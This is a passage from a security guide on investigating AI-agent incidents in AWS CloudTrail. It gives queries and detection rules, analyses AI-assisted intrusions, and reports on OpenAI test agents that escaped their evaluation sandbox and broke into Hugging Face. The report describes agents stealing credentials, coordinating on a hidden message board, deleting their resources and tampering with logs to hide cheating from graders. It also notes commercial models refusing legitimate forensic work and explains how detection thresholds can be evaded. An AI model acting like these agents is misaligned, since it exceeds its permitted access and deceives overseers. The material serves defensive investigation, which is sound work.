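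| "with an explicit deny in a service control policy" | A rule set for the organization forbids it | The agent reached a limit that someone set on purpose |
| "because no session policy allows" the action | The session's own policy leaves it out | The role may have the permission, but this session doesn't |

The guide cuts off the CreateUser message before the reason for the denial. Since January 2026, the message can also identify the exact policy behind an explicit denial if the policy is in the same account or organization (AWS, 2026). But when several types of policy deny a request, the message names only one type, so an investigator can't conclude that the request would have succeeded without that policy.

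A refused request doesn't prove bad intent, since an agent that gets the same error ten times may just be retrying. Single refusals across several unrelated services look more like probing. It is also worth searching every other session for the target of the refused request, because if `adm1n` exists, someone created it by another route.

A refusal can be missing from the caller's log when the request goes through another account's private network endpoint. A log with no refusals is therefore only moderate evidence that nobody tried a forbidden action.

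### A procedure for a suspected agent incident

1. Preserve the logs. The free event history would have dropped these September 2025 events by about 21 December. Export it for every Region, and suspend any rule that deletes trail files, invocation logs or agent traces. Save the agent's instructions, code version and settings before anyone corrects them. Invocation logging is set separately in each Region, according to AWS, so a company that had turned it on only in us-east-1 would have no prompt from the call in us-east-2.

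2. Fix the time window, in UTC. The four events span 92 minutes, but the credentials may have been valid for much longer. Start before AWS issued them and end after they expired.

3. List every session of the role in every Region, with its access keys, source addresses and client software. Compare identifiers as well as names, because AWS's responders have seen intruders create users and roles whose names imitate AWS's own.

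4. Separate successful calls from refused ones. The first show the damage, and the second show what else the caller wanted. Begin with successes that would outlast the session, such as a new user, access key or role.

5. Follow each assumed role through its AssumeRole event, as AWS's logging guide describes. The event's response should include the new access key ID. Search for that key, and repeat until no new ones turn up. CloudTrail files these events under `sts.amazonaws.com` and sign-ins under `signin.amazonaws.com`, so a search of IAM events alone misses both.

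6. Join the events to the model and agent logs, preferably by request ID. Check which endpoint the agent uses. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that model calls through that newer endpoint are data events, which are off by default.

7. Write down at least two explanations, with a record that could rule out each. For a model call these might be an intruder, an agent doing its job, and an agent that followed instructions hidden in a web page.

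8. Contain the incident. This usually can't wait for the other steps, and should start as soon as the logs are safe.

Containing an intruder can also disrupt legitimate work. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone using the role, which would include a legitimate agent. An administrator can instead block a single session, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, but that doesn't help here because the intruder's requests and the server's own have the same session name.

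After a revocation, the web application may keep trying its old credentials. A Cloud Security Alliance demonstration showed that one common Python library checks for new ones only 15 minutes before the old ones expire, and that an EC2 server tends to renew them about every six hours. The company also has to fix the original vulnerability, or the intruder can fetch the new credentials in the same way. AWS recommends allowing only version 2 of the metadata service, which requires a token that a basic request forgery can't obtain.

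### A query for the role's activity

This query covers the third and fourth steps. It runs in Athena on a trail's files, and the trail has to cover all Regions:

```sql
SELECT eventtime, awsregion, eventsource, eventname,
  useridentity.arn AS session,
  useridentity.accesskeyid AS access_key,
  sourceipaddress, useragent,
  COALESCE(errorcode, errormessage, 'no error') AS outcome,
  errormessage, requestid
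FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE useridentity.arn LIKE '%:assumed-role/webdev/%'
  AND eventtime BETWEEN '2025-09-22T09:00:00Z' AND '2025-09-23T04:00:00Z'
  AND eventtype <> 'AwsServiceEvent'
ORDER BY eventtime;
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `SELECT eventtime ...` | Returns the time, Region, service and operation |
| `useridentity.arn` | Gives the role and session name |
| `useridentity.accesskeyid` | Shows whether the credentials changed |
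| `sourceipaddress, useragent` | Gives the address and the client software |
| `COALESCE(...)` | Gives the error code, or the message if there is no code; failed sign-ins have only a message |
| `errormessage, requestid` | Adds the reason for a refusal, and the ID for matching other logs |
| `FROM cloudtrail_logs` | Names the Athena table for the trail's files |
| `WHERE ... LIKE` | Keeps every session of `webdev`, in any account |
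| `AND eventtime BETWEEN` | Starts almost seven hours before the refused request and ends 12 hours after the sign-in |
| `AND eventtype <>` | Drops the extra events that follow streamed replies |
| `ORDER BY eventtime` | Sorts the results by time |

The results won't include the AssumeRole events that opened these sessions, because those events list the caller's identity instead. They also won't include anything done under another role, so the investigator has to run the query again for each role found in the fifth step.

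### If a legitimate agent had used the same role

In the guide, the customer confirms that the web server had no business reason to use Bedrock, so any model call under `webdev` is suspicious. Suppose instead that the company runs a support agent on the server that calls Nova Pro all day to answer customers. This is a harder form of the shared-role gap, because the agent and the intruder have the same session name as well as the same role, and might even have the same access key ID.

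Because a program on the server also calls Bedrock directly, a missing `invokedBy` field wouldn't separate an intruder from service activity here, although the guide suggests it does. The source address is more useful. The agent's requests should come from the server's address, and 75.3.231.105 is a different address. But an intruder who could run commands on the server would share its address.

The company also needs the agent's own log of its calls, with each call's AWS request ID, stored where the web server can't change it. If CloudTrail has 41 Converse events in the window and the agent logged 40 of those IDs, the remaining event might be the intruder's. It might also be a call that the agent's software retried, since the log may hold only the last attempt's ID, or one that the software made just before a crash.

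| Evidence about the 17:25:48 call | Intruder elsewhere | Agent doing its job | Agent misled by a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and session name | `webdev`, instance ID | The same | The same |
| Source address | Outside the company | The server's | The server's |
| Request ID in the agent's log | Absent | Present | Present |
| Prompt in the invocation log | Probably lacks the agent's standing instructions | Standing instructions and a customer's question | The same, plus text from the page |

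The last two columns differ only in the prompt. A matching request ID would rule out the outside intruder as the source of that call, but the company would still need the invocation log to find out whether someone had steered the agent into making it.

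## Detecting AI-run intrusions in CloudTrail: two attacks

The intruder in AWS's training scenario spread four requests over 92 minutes. Two real intruders who apparently used AI were much faster. One went from stolen credentials to administrator access in about eight minutes, and the other made 56 API calls in 141 milliseconds. CloudTrail has no field that marks a caller as an AI, so analysts had to infer AI use from other signs, some of them fairly weak.

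### Eight minutes to administrator access

The security company Sysdig observed the first intrusion on 28 November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder found an access key in a public S3 bucket. The key belonged to an IAM user that the victim had probably created to automate work on Bedrock. This user could read from many services and change the code of Lambda functions.

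One of those functions ran under a role with administrator rights. The intruder replaced its code three times, until the function created a new access key for an administrator. An investigator who searches only for the stolen key could miss the CreateAccessKey event, because the function acts under its own execution role and the event should show that role. The earlier event for the code change should contain both the function and the user whose key was stolen, which links the two.

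| Stage | Trace in CloudTrail | Why it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Looking around | List, Get and Describe calls to ten services, then to Bedrock | An automation user rarely needs them all |
| Trying roles | Refused AssumeRole requests, some for accounts outside the organization | The company's own programs know which roles they use |
| Gaining rights | Three code changes to one function, then a new key for an administrator | Functions seldom create keys for people |
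| Using models | A check of the invocation log's settings, then calls to nine models | Few programs need nine models |
| Renting hardware | Five failed launches of a large GPU server, then a smaller one | The smaller one cost $32.77 an hour |

Sysdig counts 19 identities in the attack, five IAM users and 14 role sessions. The sessions came from six roles, so there were 11 users and roles to review. One of the users was new, and the intruder had given it full administrator rights.

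The intruder checked that model invocation logging was off before calling any models. No log therefore contains the prompts, although CloudTrail shows which models the intruder used. The intruder also copied CloudWatch logs, so a company that keeps its agents' prompts there could have them stolen in a similar attack.

### Signs that a model was involved

Brucato and Clark give several reasons for thinking that the intruder used a large language model throughout. They aren't equally good.

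| Sign | Source | Another explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access in eight minutes | CloudTrail | A script prepared in advance | Weak |
| Thorough comments and error handling in code written very quickly | Lambda function | A careful programmer with old code to reuse | Moderate |
| A link to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist | Script in an S3 bucket | A person's guess at the address | Strong, for that script |
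| Requests for roles in accounts 123456789012 and 210987654321 | CloudTrail | Placeholders left in example code | Weak to moderate |
| A session named `claude-session` | CloudTrail | A label for the models the intruder wanted | Weak |

The missing repository is the most convincing of these signs. Models often generate plausible addresses that don't exist, and a person who wanted training code would more likely copy a link that worked. The account numbers are less convincing than Sysdig suggests, because the first also appears in AWS's sample events and a person could have copied it from there. The session name, `claude-session`, might refer to what the intruder was after rather than the tool used, since the intruder wanted access to Claude models on Bedrock and had planned to create a user called `claude-bedrock-access`.

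Most of this evidence concerns who wrote the code. It is harder to tell who chose each step. The intruder's first version of the function targeted a user called `adminGH`, who turned out not to be an administrator, and later versions targeted a different user. Someone or something read the results and picked a new target within minutes. An agent could do that, but so could a skilled person using a chatbot to write the code. A model very likely wrote some of the code, and it is plausible, though far from proved, that one directed the attack.

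### 56 calls in 141 milliseconds

Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day intrusion that involved eight AWS identities in four accounts. Elastic, which makes search and security software, calls it AI-run. At one point the intruder made 56 API calls in 141 milliseconds, a rate of about 400 a second.

This speed is clear evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can send parallel requests just as fast. The speed also suggests that no model chose the calls one at a time. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AI agent that AWS observed on a decoy server. That agent needed up to 348 milliseconds to pick a tool after reading the descriptions, more than twice the length of the whole CyberStrikeAI burst. Its 94 actions in 12.7 minutes average about one every eight seconds. In the CyberStrikeAI case, a model may have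 started a program that then made the 56 calls on its own.

The evidence that AI was involved therefore depends mainly on the tool. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* describes CyberStrikeAI as a public platform that combines AI orchestration with more than 100 offensive tools. An intruder who used it probably used AI, but could also have run some of the tools directly. Anyone can download the platform, so its presence doesn't identify the attacker.

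CyberStrikeAI can leave its name in the log. An Elastic rule listed on detection.fyi searches for the user agent strings that such platforms send with their requests, which CloudTrail would record in `userAgent`. A match is much better evidence of AI tooling than speed is, though it doesn't prove that a model made any particular decision. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that no AI tooling was used, since the client supplies the string and can change it.

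Logs from the attacker's side would be better still. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) had these for one attack in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* because the operator's logs had leaked, which an ordinary victim can't count on.

CloudTrail records times in whole seconds, which is too coarse to measure such a burst. The 56 events would share one timestamp, or two if the burst crossed from one second to the next. From those timestamps alone, an investigator could tell only that the rate was at least 28 calls a second. The figure of 141 milliseconds presumably came from a more precise clock.

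### Alarms on single events

Some events in the Sysdig case are rare enough to deserve an alarm on their own. One way to set this up is a CloudWatch metric filter, which turns matching log entries into a number. It takes four steps:

1. Have a trail copy its events into a CloudWatch log group.
2. Give the log group a filter pattern for the events of interest.
3. Have the filter add 1 to a metric, such as `SensitiveCalls`, for every match.
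4. Set an alarm that adds up the metric each minute and notifies someone when the total reaches 1.

A pattern for the Sysdig traces could be:

```
{ ($.eventName = "CreateAccessKey") ||
  ($.eventName = "UpdateFunctionCode*") ||
  ($.eventName = "GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration") }
```

The asterisk is needed because CloudTrail adds a version to some Lambda event names. A filter for the plain name would miss `UpdateFunctionConfiguration20150331v2`, for example, which appears in Sysdig's report. The third event is worth including because Sysdig has seen intruders make the same check in earlier thefts of model access. An administrator may also make it occasionally, but the resulting false alarms seem acceptable.

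The alarm contains only a number, so whoever receives it has to search the log group for the event. An EventBridge rule passes on the whole event instead:

```json
{
  "source": ["aws.iam"],
  "detail-type": ["AWS API Call via CloudTrail"],
  "detail": { "eventName": ["CreateAccessKey"] }
}
```

The rule can start a program that disables the new key without waiting for a person. The rule has to be in us-east-1, where CloudTrail logs IAM events. By default, EventBridge rules ignore read-only management events, so the intruder's long search through ten services would not trigger one. Even with those events included, EventBridge checks each event separately and can't recognise a burst of them.

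Alarms are also commonly set for refused calls, but the refusals can distract responders from the calls that succeeded. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports on attackers linked to AntiFox, another AI attack platform, who reached production secrets in AWS even though AWS blocked some of their calls. A responder who saw only the alarm for the blocked calls might conclude that the permissions had stopped the attack.

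### Alarms on unusual behaviour

GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, reads CloudTrail management events directly and doesn't need a trail. It compares requests with the past behaviour of the account and its users, and reports departures as findings. It should catch changes such as an automation user suddenly listing every role and trying to assume several of them. The customer doesn't have to choose a threshold, but can't see exactly what it is. GuardDuty also sends its findings to EventBridge, so a company can use the same automatic response for both.

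A rate rule is easier to inspect. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* (2024), last updated in November 2026, is meant to catch someone exploring an account with stolen credentials. It works like this:

1. Sort CloudTrail events into ten-second windows.
2. Keep requests from the AWS command line tool to 13 services, if the operation's name begins with Describe, Get, List or Generate.
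3. Group them by the caller's full `arn`.
4. Count the different operations in each group.
5. Raise an alert if there are more than five.

The lowest count that triggers the rule is six operations in ten seconds, or 0.6 a second. The CyberStrikeAI burst ran at about 660 times that rate, but this doesn't mean the rule would have caught it. The rule counts different operations, not calls. Here are some invented ways to divide the same 56 calls:

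| Division of the 56 calls | Highest count for one identity | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| One identity calls DescribeInstances 56 times | 1 | No |
| One identity calls 14 operations, four times each | 14 | Yes |
| Eight identities each make seven calls to seven operations | 7 | Yes |
| Eight identities each make seven calls to five operations | 5 | No |

Even the second and third rows would produce no alert if the requests came from a Python program instead of the command line tool. A burst could also fall across two windows, which would split the count. The chance of that is only about 1.4% for a burst lasting 141 milliseconds, but a search that takes several seconds could easily span two windows.

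The Sysdig intruder changed network address for every request, which wouldn't have affected this rule because it groups by identity. But the rule covers only six of the ten services that Sysdig lists, and it leaves out Bedrock. Once the intruder had spread the work over 14 role sessions, the rule would also have counted each session separately, because each would have had its own `arn`.

Another Elastic rule, in the AWS list on detection.fyi, looks for one temporary session token used from several IP addresses. It gives more weight to cases where the cities, networks and client programs also differ. The intruder's frequent address changes, a precaution against one kind of search, might have triggered this rule.

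### Rules that fit the CyberStrikeAI case

Elastic built two detections for the CyberStrikeAI intrusion. Its public collection also has three rules that bear on the known facts of the case. The first needs only a single request, and the other two have thresholds far below 400 calls a second:

| Rule | What triggers it | Applied to this intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI attack platform | Client text that identifies CyberStrikeAI or a similar platform | One request is enough, if the text is there |
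| Mixed clients | `curl` and at least two other kinds of client from one address within a minute, with 20 or more requests and at least two different outcomes | 56 requests are enough, if the clients were mixed |
| Credential checks | Three or more identities calling GetCallerIdentity from one address within ten minutes | Eight identities are enough, but the rule excludes assumed roles |

GetCallerIdentity returns the account and identity behind a set of credentials, and it needs no permissions, so intruders often use it to test stolen keys.

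The mixed-clients rule is based on the fact that AI attack platforms tend to switch between tools during an attack. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) similarly reports that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. However, according to the rule's description, other automation produces the same mix. A company whose coding assistants use `curl`, Python and the AWS tool from one office address could see this alert every day.

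For stolen model access, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when someone lists Bedrock's models with a permanent key and then calls a model, regardless of the call rate. The intruder in the Sysdig case also listed models and then used them. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* requires at least 500 calls to one model by one identity. An intruder who tried nine models a few times each would stay far below that threshold.

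### Detection delay

An alert also has to arrive in time. On top of CloudTrail's usual delay of about five minutes, Elastic sets its discovery rule to run every five minutes, which adds up to five more. Suppose the Sysdig intruder's search first crossed the rule's threshold two minutes into the attack, and that someone needed ten minutes to read the alert and disable the key:

| Step | Minutes added | Minutes since the start |
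|---|---|---|
| The search crosses the threshold | | 2 |
| CloudTrail delivers the events | 5 | 7 |
| The rule next runs | 0 to 5 | 7 to 12 |
| Someone disables the key | 10 | 17 to 22 |

The intruder had administrator access at minute 8. At best, the alert comes one minute before that. If delivery takes 15 minutes, the alert comes at least nine minutes after. By then, disabling the stolen key isn't enough, because the intruder has new keys.

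Automatic response removes the ten minutes of human work but not the delivery time. An alarm on the change to the function's code would probably also have been too late, since the change came near the end of the eight minutes. Preventing the change seems more useful. Sysdig recommends limiting who can change each function's code and giving functions only the permissions they need. A company can also set an organization-wide rule that allows only approved models.

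An alert at minute 12 would still have been useful, because the intruder had not yet called the models, tried to rent GPU servers or copied much of the company's data. In the CyberStrikeAI case, no alarm could have interrupted a burst of 141 milliseconds, but the intrusion lasted 16 days. If the burst came early, a response within 22 minutes would have prevented nearly all of the intrusion. Even attacks sped up by AI can leave time to respond. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one that took 72 hours instead of weeks, though an alert on the first day would help only if someone read it promptly.

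### False alarms from the company's own agents

People may not read alerts promptly when most of them are false. Elastic rates its discovery rule as low severity and warns that inventory scripts, deployment tools and security scanners can trigger it. An agent that inspects an account before starting a task would also trigger it. If the invoice company had 12 such agents and each started 50 tasks a day, the rule could produce 600 alerts a day, or 18,000 a month, and one real intrusion among them would be easy to miss.

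ThaiCERT's *CrowdStrike Says AI Has Become Both a Weapon and a Target* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike now sees 2.5 AI-generated signals for every human-generated one. CrowdStrike's systems reduce more than 14 million alerts a day to about 36,000 incidents for customers.

Exempting the agents' roles from the rule would be a mistake for any agent with useful permissions, because an intruder who stole its credentials would be exempt too. Raising the threshold for everyone is only slightly better. If the busiest agent uses 40 operations in ten seconds, a threshold above 40 would miss an intruder who uses 20 from the account of a clerk who normally uses two.

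Another option is to keep a noisy rule but not page anyone when it matches. Elastic does this with its rule *AWS EC2 Multi-Region DescribeInstances API Calls*, which flags a search for servers across several Regions. Elastic advises against treating a match as an incident by itself and suggests combining it with other signals. For example, a search across Regions followed by the creation of an access key would justify paging someone at night, even if neither event would on its own.

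Fast agents can also run into AWS's request limits. AWS counts each IAM request against every limit that applies to it, including some that cover the whole account, and returns an error when the caller exceeds one. A sudden run of these errors could come from an intruder sending a burst of requests or an agent stuck in a loop. AWS recommends first finding the callers with the most requests, which helps in either case.

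### A baseline for each role

A baseline is a record of what a role normally does, against which a rule can compare new events. This Athena query gives a starting point by counting each role's calls and different operations per minute for November:

```sql
SELECT useridentity.sessioncontext.sessionissuer.arn AS role,
  substr(eventtime, 1, 16) AS minute,
  COUNT(DISTINCT eventid) AS calls,
  COUNT(DISTINCT eventname) AS operations
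FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE useridentity.type = 'AssumedRole'
  AND eventtime BETWEEN '2026-11-01T00:00:00Z' AND '2026-11-30T23:59:59Z'
GROUP BY 1, 2
ORDER BY calls DESC;
```

The rate is often the least informative part of the baseline. Suppose an intruder stole the credentials of `tidy-up`, the company's archiving agent, and made 56 calls with them:

| | Usual for `tidy-up` | The intruder |
|---|---|---|
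| Calls in a minute | Up to 900 | 56 |
| Operations | List, copy and delete files | List users, create an access key |
| Network | AWS, in one Region | A home internet provider |
| Models | One | Several |

The intruder's call rate is similar to that of `tidy-up` on a quiet morning. The operations are a much clearer sign of an intrusion, because an archiving agent has no reason to create access keys. A company can therefore allow each agent its normal call rate and alert the first time a role uses an operation, network or model.

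Elastic has a similar rule for the roles of EC2 servers. *AWS EC2 Role GetCallerIdentity from New Source AS Organization* raises an alert when a server's role session makes an identity check from a network owner not seen with that session in the past ten days. Repeated checks from the same network don't raise more alerts, which removes most of the unhelpful ones.

That rule uses the full `arn`, including the session name. This works for servers because the session name is the machine's ID, which doesn't change. It would work badly for an agent that starts a new session for each task, because every task would look like a new identity. The query above avoids this by grouping on the role in `sessionIssuer`. Per-task sessions make attribution much easier, so changing the rule is better than giving them up.

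A baseline is less useful when agents share a role. If `invoice-helper` and `tidy-up` act under one role, reading invoices and deleting files are both normal for that role, so a deletion by `invoice-helper` raises no alert. The company can instead build a separate baseline for each agent, using the session names or source identity that AWS recommends for shared roles.

A company also has to revise the baseline when it updates an agent. A new version may use operations that the old one never did, and people would learn to ignore alarms if each release set off a week of false ones. To avoid this, the company can record the release date and the expected new operations in advance, and alert only on other new operations.

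An intruder who stays long enough can become part of the baseline. The CyberStrikeAI intrusion lasted 16 days. A rule with a ten-day history would alert when the intruder first used a new network, but not again as long as the intruder kept using it. For changes to permissions or keys, it would be safer to approve a fixed list of operations for each role than to build the list from the log.

A baseline also doesn't help much when someone tricks an agent into misusing its ordinary permissions. If a hidden instruction in a document makes `tidy-up` delete the wrong invoices, the role, network, operation and rate are all normal, and only the file names are wrong.

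## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: two sets of logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see much of what the agents had done but didn't know who ran them. OpenAI had records of its agents' work but didn't connect those records to the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had stopped it.

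The test was based on ExploitGym, a benchmark of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's August technical report describes agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks. They reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages, and entered Hugging Face through its system for processing datasets.

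| Date (UTC) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Gets an alert and lets the evaluation continue | |
| 5 July | Gets another alert and finds that someone has taken over Artifactory | |
| 7 July | Resumes its cyber evaluations | |
| 11 July | | A production server gives the agents internal data at 04:38 |
| 13 July | | Cuts off the agents; last recovered action at 14:14 |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion, operator unknown |
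| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data | |
| 19 July | Gets a third alert and starts stopping the evaluation | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

### How Hugging Face noticed

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face hadn't given them high enough priority and nobody had combined them in time. Both accounts could be right if Hugging Face combined the signals late.

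The agents were active inside Hugging Face for nearly 58 hours, from early Saturday to Monday afternoon. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

The signals included 84 denied operations against Hugging Face's stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). These were about 0.5% of the actions the company later recovered, so they would have been easy to miss. The agents still obtained one object containing 136 keys, so, as in the AntiFox attacks, the denials didn't mean that the controls had worked.

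### 17,600 actions from the agents' own logs

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It published them on 27 July in a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which explains where the actions came from.

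Most of the reconstruction started from the agents' logs rather than Hugging Face's. The agents had broken into a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. They used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while it was working to stop the intrusion.

The investigators mapped these logs to shell commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the evaluation. They then looked for the same actions in Hugging Face's own records from its API, its dataset-processing machines and the pod where the agents had run code. (A pod is a small group of containers that Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, manages together.)

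OpenAI's report describes an action that would suit this method. At 04:35 on 11 July the agents uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face, and at 04:38 they requested its first rows. A production server opened the dataset and returned some of its own internal settings. The API records should contain the upload, the request and the account whose token the agents used. If the sandbox log also contains the command and the reply, with the same dataset name and nearly the same times, the two logs almost certainly record the same action.

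The matching matters because the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have changed the logs there. This is plausible because OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used, but OpenAI's protections didn't cover this sandbox, which belonged to a third party.

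Hugging Face could check an action against its own records only if the action had touched its systems. The daily counts reported by noze give an idea of how much that leaves out:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up the sandbox as a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking around |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
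| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

The agents took 4,914 of these actions, or 28%, in the two days before they got into production. Some were visits to Hugging Face's public site, which its API logs may cover. The company probably had only the records from the sandbox for the rest.

The total is also a minimum. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs from the sandbox, and OpenAI's report describes other routes the agents used, including requests relayed through Artifactory and a public screenshot service.

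Readers also can't tell from the total how many agents there were. Hugging Face's timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent", while OpenAI describes many agents in separate evaluation runs, which shared credentials and techniques on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the AI evaluation organisation's staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, also describes a coordinated attack by several agents. According to OpenAI, at least two of them had used the same sandbox, so the sandbox's logs would have the same problem as CloudTrail events from a shared role.

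### AI models as investigators

Reading 17,600 actions by hand wasn't practical. Hugging Face ran AI agents over the log to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Decoding made the largest difference. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent, so an ordinary text search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face worked out the key and recovered the rest. A company that relied on the text search would have replaced only that quarter and left the other stolen secrets working.

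Hugging Face began the analysis with commercial models, which refused some of it. According to noze, the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable. Investigating an attack with a model requires giving it real attack commands and stolen credentials, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish this from an attempt to carry out an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which would have been a good reason to run the model locally even without the refusals.

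Hugging Face doesn't see its experience as an argument against such filters. If a provider relaxed them for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would soon make the same claim. Relaxing them only for vetted users seems a better compromise, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. But a company has to arrange this access before an incident. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that incident tools will work on real attack material. An easy test is to give the model the company plans to use the logs of an old incident and see whether it refuses.

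A person also needs to check the model's findings. If they check 300 of the 6,280 clusters, chosen at random, and find no mistakes, the true error rate is very likely below 1%, or about 63 clusters. Checking every cluster that involves a credential would also be worthwhile, since one missed key could let an intruder back in.

OpenAI found that its models sometimes printed output designed to mislead automated graders. Similar text in an attacker's log could mislead the model that analyses it, so the model shouldn't have credentials or be able to change anything.

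### Finding the operator

On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model had driven the attack, or whether it was a hosted model or one the attacker had downloaded. The identities in its records belonged to people who had nothing to do with the attack, because the agents had worked from another company's sandbox, used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and passed commands and results through public websites.

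Hugging Face's investigation had turned up a better clue, the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service, though OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed it or whether the name was recognisable as OpenAI's. Even a recognisable name wouldn't have proved that OpenAI was behind the intrusion, because intruders often route traffic through machines they have broken into, and OpenAI might have been another victim.

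The answer came from a request about something else. On 20 July OpenAI was investigating an attack on its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that its agents had used. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them. As Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts, Hugging Face replied that it already had, because someone had used them in the attack it had just disclosed. The two companies then compared what else they had:

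| Found in both investigations | Points to OpenAI's agents because | Could mislead because |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | The agents had kept copies | Agents had found other Hugging Face tokens in public, where anyone could take them |
| The hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory | OpenAI ran that service | An outsider could have relayed traffic through it |
| The outside storage account | The agents kept stolen data there | Its password was public too |

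Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three did. OpenAI could also check them against the records of its own test runs, which no outsider could do.

OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible, but gave few details at first. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) compared OpenAI's short update with Hugging Face's 23-page report in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's report was the fullest public account until OpenAI published its technical report in late August.

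### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a chance to intervene two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a search for open connections on other machines) inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

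The report doesn't give their reason. A port sweep may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability. A company that runs such tests must see a lot of alarming activity that is supposed to happen, and a responder who knows which evaluation caused an alert may think there is nothing left to investigate. But agents in that evaluation had no legitimate reason to use the package service to exchange notes.

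The agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on the evening of 26 June and created two administrator accounts within about 20 minutes. OpenAI reports that it did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service and caused an outage late the previous day. Anyone who checked for new accounts on 27 June would very likely have seen the problem, however they interpreted the port sweep.

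One internal team noticed agents using the message board in late May, and the incident responders identified it on 27 June. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response still weren't aware of it in early July. The information existed but didn't reach the people who could act on it, so more logging wouldn't have fixed this.

It is less clear that stopping the run would have prevented the intrusion. After the outage, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by another route at 00:06 on 8 July. A pause on 27 June might have ended the same way unless it had lasted until someone understood what the agents had been doing.

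OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the report disappointing on this point and complained of a lack of reflection about the company's decisions. That criticism seems fair, because the report reconstructs the agents' actions to the minute but devotes one sentence to the decision to let them continue.

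### What OpenAI's records held

The July announcement says OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. The alert that started the response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents. It was triggered by unusual API calls from Artifactory's roles. These calls were part of an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the technical report says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

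Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of a server. At 17:11 they deleted some of the pods and storage volumes they had created. An investigator looking into the deleted pods and volumes the next day would have needed a record kept elsewhere.

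Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it had several kinds of evidence:

| Record | What it could show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of test runs | The model's written reasoning, its actions and its answers | Far too many to read by hand |
| The message board | Requests, credentials and techniques that agents shared | Agents wrote it |
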